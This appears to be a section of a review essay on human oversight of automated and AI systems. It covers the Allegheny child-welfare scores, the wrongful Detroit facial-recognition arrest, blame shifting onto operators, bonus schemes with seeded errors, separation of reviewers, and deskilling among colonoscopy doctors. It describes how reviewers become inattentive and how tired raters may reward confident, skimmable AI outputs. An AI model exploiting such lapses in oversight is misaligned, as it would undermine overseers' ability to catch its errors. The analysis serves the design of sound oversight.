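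Evidence for this reply comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could assess a family without the score.

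In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers, by contrast, overrides had little to do with whether the model was biased. Discretion probably helps most when overseers have relevant information that the system lacks or has processed incorrectly. An agency can test whether its staff have such information, which supports Green's first stage. But a test can include only problems that somebody foresaw, so it will tend to understate how useful people are in unforeseen cases. The agency can partly correct for this by asking caseworkers for unusual cases from their files.

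Public approval is a weaker safeguard. Voters may be happy with a score whose errors fall on a small and unpopular group.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Green's examples include the arrest of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for about 30 hours in January 2020 over a watch theft he had nothing to do with. Facial recognition software had linked a poor image from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photo of him. At least four people could then have stopped the case.

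| Person | What they could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | Reject every match the software suggested | Find out where Williams was at the time of the theft |
| Detective | Look for other evidence, such as an alibi, or drop the lead | Identify the thief reliably from a poor image |
| Security contractor who viewed a photo line-up | Say that none of the photos matched | Recognise the thief from memory, because she had only watched the video |
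| Magistrate | Refuse the arrest warrant | Consider weaknesses in the evidence that, according to Williams's lawsuit, the police left out |

The examiner had warned in the report that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The detective's line-up did little to confirm the match, because the contractor compared Williams's photo with the same video that the software had used. The software had picked him because he resembled the thief, so she was likely to pick him too.

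Each of the four had the power to stop the arrest, but only the detective was well placed to gather independent evidence. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest someone identified by facial recognition, or by a line-up that directly follows a facial recognition search, without independent evidence. This rule is more specific than a general duty to review the software's output, and a magistrate can check whether the police have followed it.

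### Blame without power

After such failures, people may be tempted to blame the last person who could have said no. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a human operator can take the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

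One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought the valve had closed, and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Early accounts blamed them. The presidential commission that investigated agreed that they had made mistakes, but also criticised their training, the written procedures and the design of the control room.

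Laux's principle of accountability could create a moral crumple zone if the benefits office applied it only to caseworkers. They would then have good reason to make the decision that was easiest to defend, which would often be to follow the score. The office can avoid this by listing the likely failures before it starts and recording who could prevent each one. A caseworker might answer for ignoring a letter in the file, the vendor for a faulty update, and the manager for a quota that allows three minutes per claim.

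Medical negligence law raises a similar problem. In *'Team-in-the-loop'*, Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023) describe the English *Bolam* test, which judges a doctor's care against a reasonable body of opinion among fellow practitioners. If most doctors come to follow a diagnostic tool, a doctor who fears a lawsuit could find it safer to follow the tool too, even when she doubts its result.

An overseer needs authority that matches her responsibility. For AI agents, this should include the power to shape an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts work, which Passi and Singh call steering. Someone who can only approve or reject single actions has much less influence over what goes wrong. Authority also depends on rank. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 report which found that England's health service classed digital specialists as clerical staff for pay and had few of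 them in senior posts. The employees who best understand an AI tool may therefore find it hard to challenge a consultant who relies on it.

### What it costs to reward vigilance

A reviewer with plenty of authority may still have little reason to look for faults. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which better AI makes it more expensive to keep people checking its work. Each check takes effort but brings a benefit only if the AI has made a mistake.

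Suppose a check costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and finds a fault, if there is one, 80% of the time. Her employer cannot see whether she checked, so it pays her a bonus *B* for each fault she finds. If a share *b* of outputs is faulty, a check earns her 0.8 × *b* × *B* on average. This covers her effort only if

*B* ≥ 1 / (0.8 × *b*)

The bonus must be at least $125 if one output in 100 is faulty, and at least $12,500 if one in 10,000 is.

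The employer pays $1 per output on average in both cases, because the reviewer earns the higher bonus much less often. But a reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day would find about one fault every 125 working days with the better AI, and four every five days with the worse one. Many people would rather have a smaller, more certain income, and a $12,500 bonus might tempt some to invent faults.

The cost rises sharply if the employer sees only whether the final output is correct and pays for that. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses this case, which includes Bastani and Cachon's result. The reviewer is now paid even when the AI was right without her help, so checking raises her chance of payment by only 0.8 × *b*. The payment per correct output still has to be $125 with the less reliable AI and $12,500 with the more reliable one. Because she collects it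 nearly every time, having her check one output would cost the employer about that much.

Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules, such as a prize for a month without errors, cannot fully solve the problem. Under any rule that rewards only accuracy, the payment needed grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, though it may grow much more slowly than in this example.

Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. If the employer plants errors in 1% of outputs, a reviewer will see about one error in every 100 outputs, however good the AI becomes. The table shows the lowest bonus that makes checking worthwhile for the reviewer, if the bonus is the same for real and planted errors.

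| Outputs with real faults | No seeded errors | 1% seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $125 | $63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $12,500 | $124 |

If the employer pays only for seeded errors, the bonus is $125 in both cases. This is easier to administer because the employer already knows the right answers. But the employer must not pay for rejections alone, because with 1% seeded errors, a reviewer who rejected everything would earn an average of $1.25 per output without checking anything. Yin and colleagues avoid this by paying only when the reviewer submits the correct answer.

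These models assume that people weigh only money against effort. Many reviewers also care about doing the job well, and large bonuses could weaken that motive. The improvement that Shaw and Nave saw with rewards and feedback may not occur when faults are rare, because their chatbot was wrong about half the time.

An organisation can also change the reviewers' task instead of their pay. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, oversight costs less when an AI system is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people can concentrate on the tasks it does badly. Organisations may otherwise choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or stop reviewing and accept occasional failures.

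### Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval

Even a well-designed bonus can fail if the reviewer gains more by approving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an AI output should oversee it, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the benefits office, the fraud unit should not review its own decisions if its budget grows with the payments it stops.

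This separation is difficult with AI agents because the person who wants the work finished often also approves each step. A company cannot afford a second person for every user, but it can require someone outside the project to approve the few actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting a customer database. An outsider has less to gain from approving an action but usually knows less about the project, so she needs time to learn what the action will do.

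Somebody also has to check the outsider, and somebody else has to check that person. An organisation can avoid an endless chain of checkers by letting people in different positions check one another. In the benefits office, the auditor tests the caseworkers, the appeals body sees some of the errors the auditor missed, and the caseworkers can report a careless auditor to the city council.

Claimants are useful checkers too, because they know their own circumstances and have a strong reason to object when the office wrongly stops their payments. But hardly anyone complains about receiving too much money, so the office needs random audits to find the fraud that its caseworkers let through.

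Medicine already has overlapping checks of this kind. Morgan and colleagues list licensing, professional bodies, disciplinary tribunals, the courts and peers who question one another's decisions. But junior doctors may hesitate to contradict senior ones, and the checks also depend on people outside the hospital who know enough to judge the work. Such people are harder to find for new technology. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

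### Losing the skill to oversee

Overseers can also lose the knowledge that their authority depends on. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction.

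*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

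The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through using AI, and some later work is more reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with such software later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets another colonoscopy study as a sign that doctors learn from the software. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but it is not enough to conclude that AI generally makes doctors worse.

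A single clinic would have trouble detecting such a decline. If it compared 200 unaided procedures before with 200 after, a 6-point drop from 28% to 22% would have a margin of error of more than 8 points. Clinics would have to pool their records or test doctors on recorded cases.

In theory, the loss could get worse as AI improves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, credited to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn by working on cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they have to work on at least this share of cases:

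*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* measures how much a person learns from a failure, and *γ* measures how much her skill fades when she leaves a case to the AI. If *φ* is ten times *γ* and the AI fails in 10% of cases, people have to work on half of all cases. The share rises to 91% at a failure rate of 1% and to 99% at 0.1%. The paper's own estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten.

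These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper also considers the case where checking a correct output teaches something. If it teaches a tenth as much as a failure does, the required share in the example never exceeds about 50%. Better AI still makes practice more necessary, but the department no longer has to do nearly all the work by hand.

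### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI degrades the abilities it requires. They build on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators out of practice and poorly informed just when they have to take over. An overseer of AI agents gathers less evidence herself, loses track of what the system is doing and starts relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says.

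They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve outputs that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success and train on them, the next system will produce more such outputs, and overseers will scrutinise them even less.

Each step is plausible, but much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people whose job is to check the AI. The Polish doctors, for example, used the software as an aid during their own procedures. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is very indirect evidence about whether a reviewer will miss a fault.

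They recommend that employers rotate staff between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers should also protect time for breaks and divide long watches among several people. They could give a reviewer who misses seeded errors a break, a different task or retraining. These measures do not rely on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. But monitoring reviewers so closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data for other purposes.

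They consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The two tasks do differ, but that does not show that people will fail to adapt, and a study that covers only three months after the software arrived cannot settle the question.

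Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with others who think better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. But they point out that people need attention and judgment to use these tools, and that no tool can make up for a shift that is too long.

One answer to the objection that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary is that this relies on future advances, while laws and safety policies already require oversight. Training AI on human ratings doesn't remove the need for oversight either, since tired raters reward outputs they fail to question.

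The remedies have drawbacks that Mitchell and colleagues largely do not examine. Doctors who practise without AI on real cases get useful work done, but they may miss a tumour that the AI would have found. A radiology department can largely avoid this by having doctors record their own reading of each scan before they see the AI's answer, so that they get practice and the patient still benefits from the AI. In a colonoscopy, the doctor has to find growths while the camera is inside the patient, so a clinic may have to rely on recorded procedures and simulators to preserve this skill.
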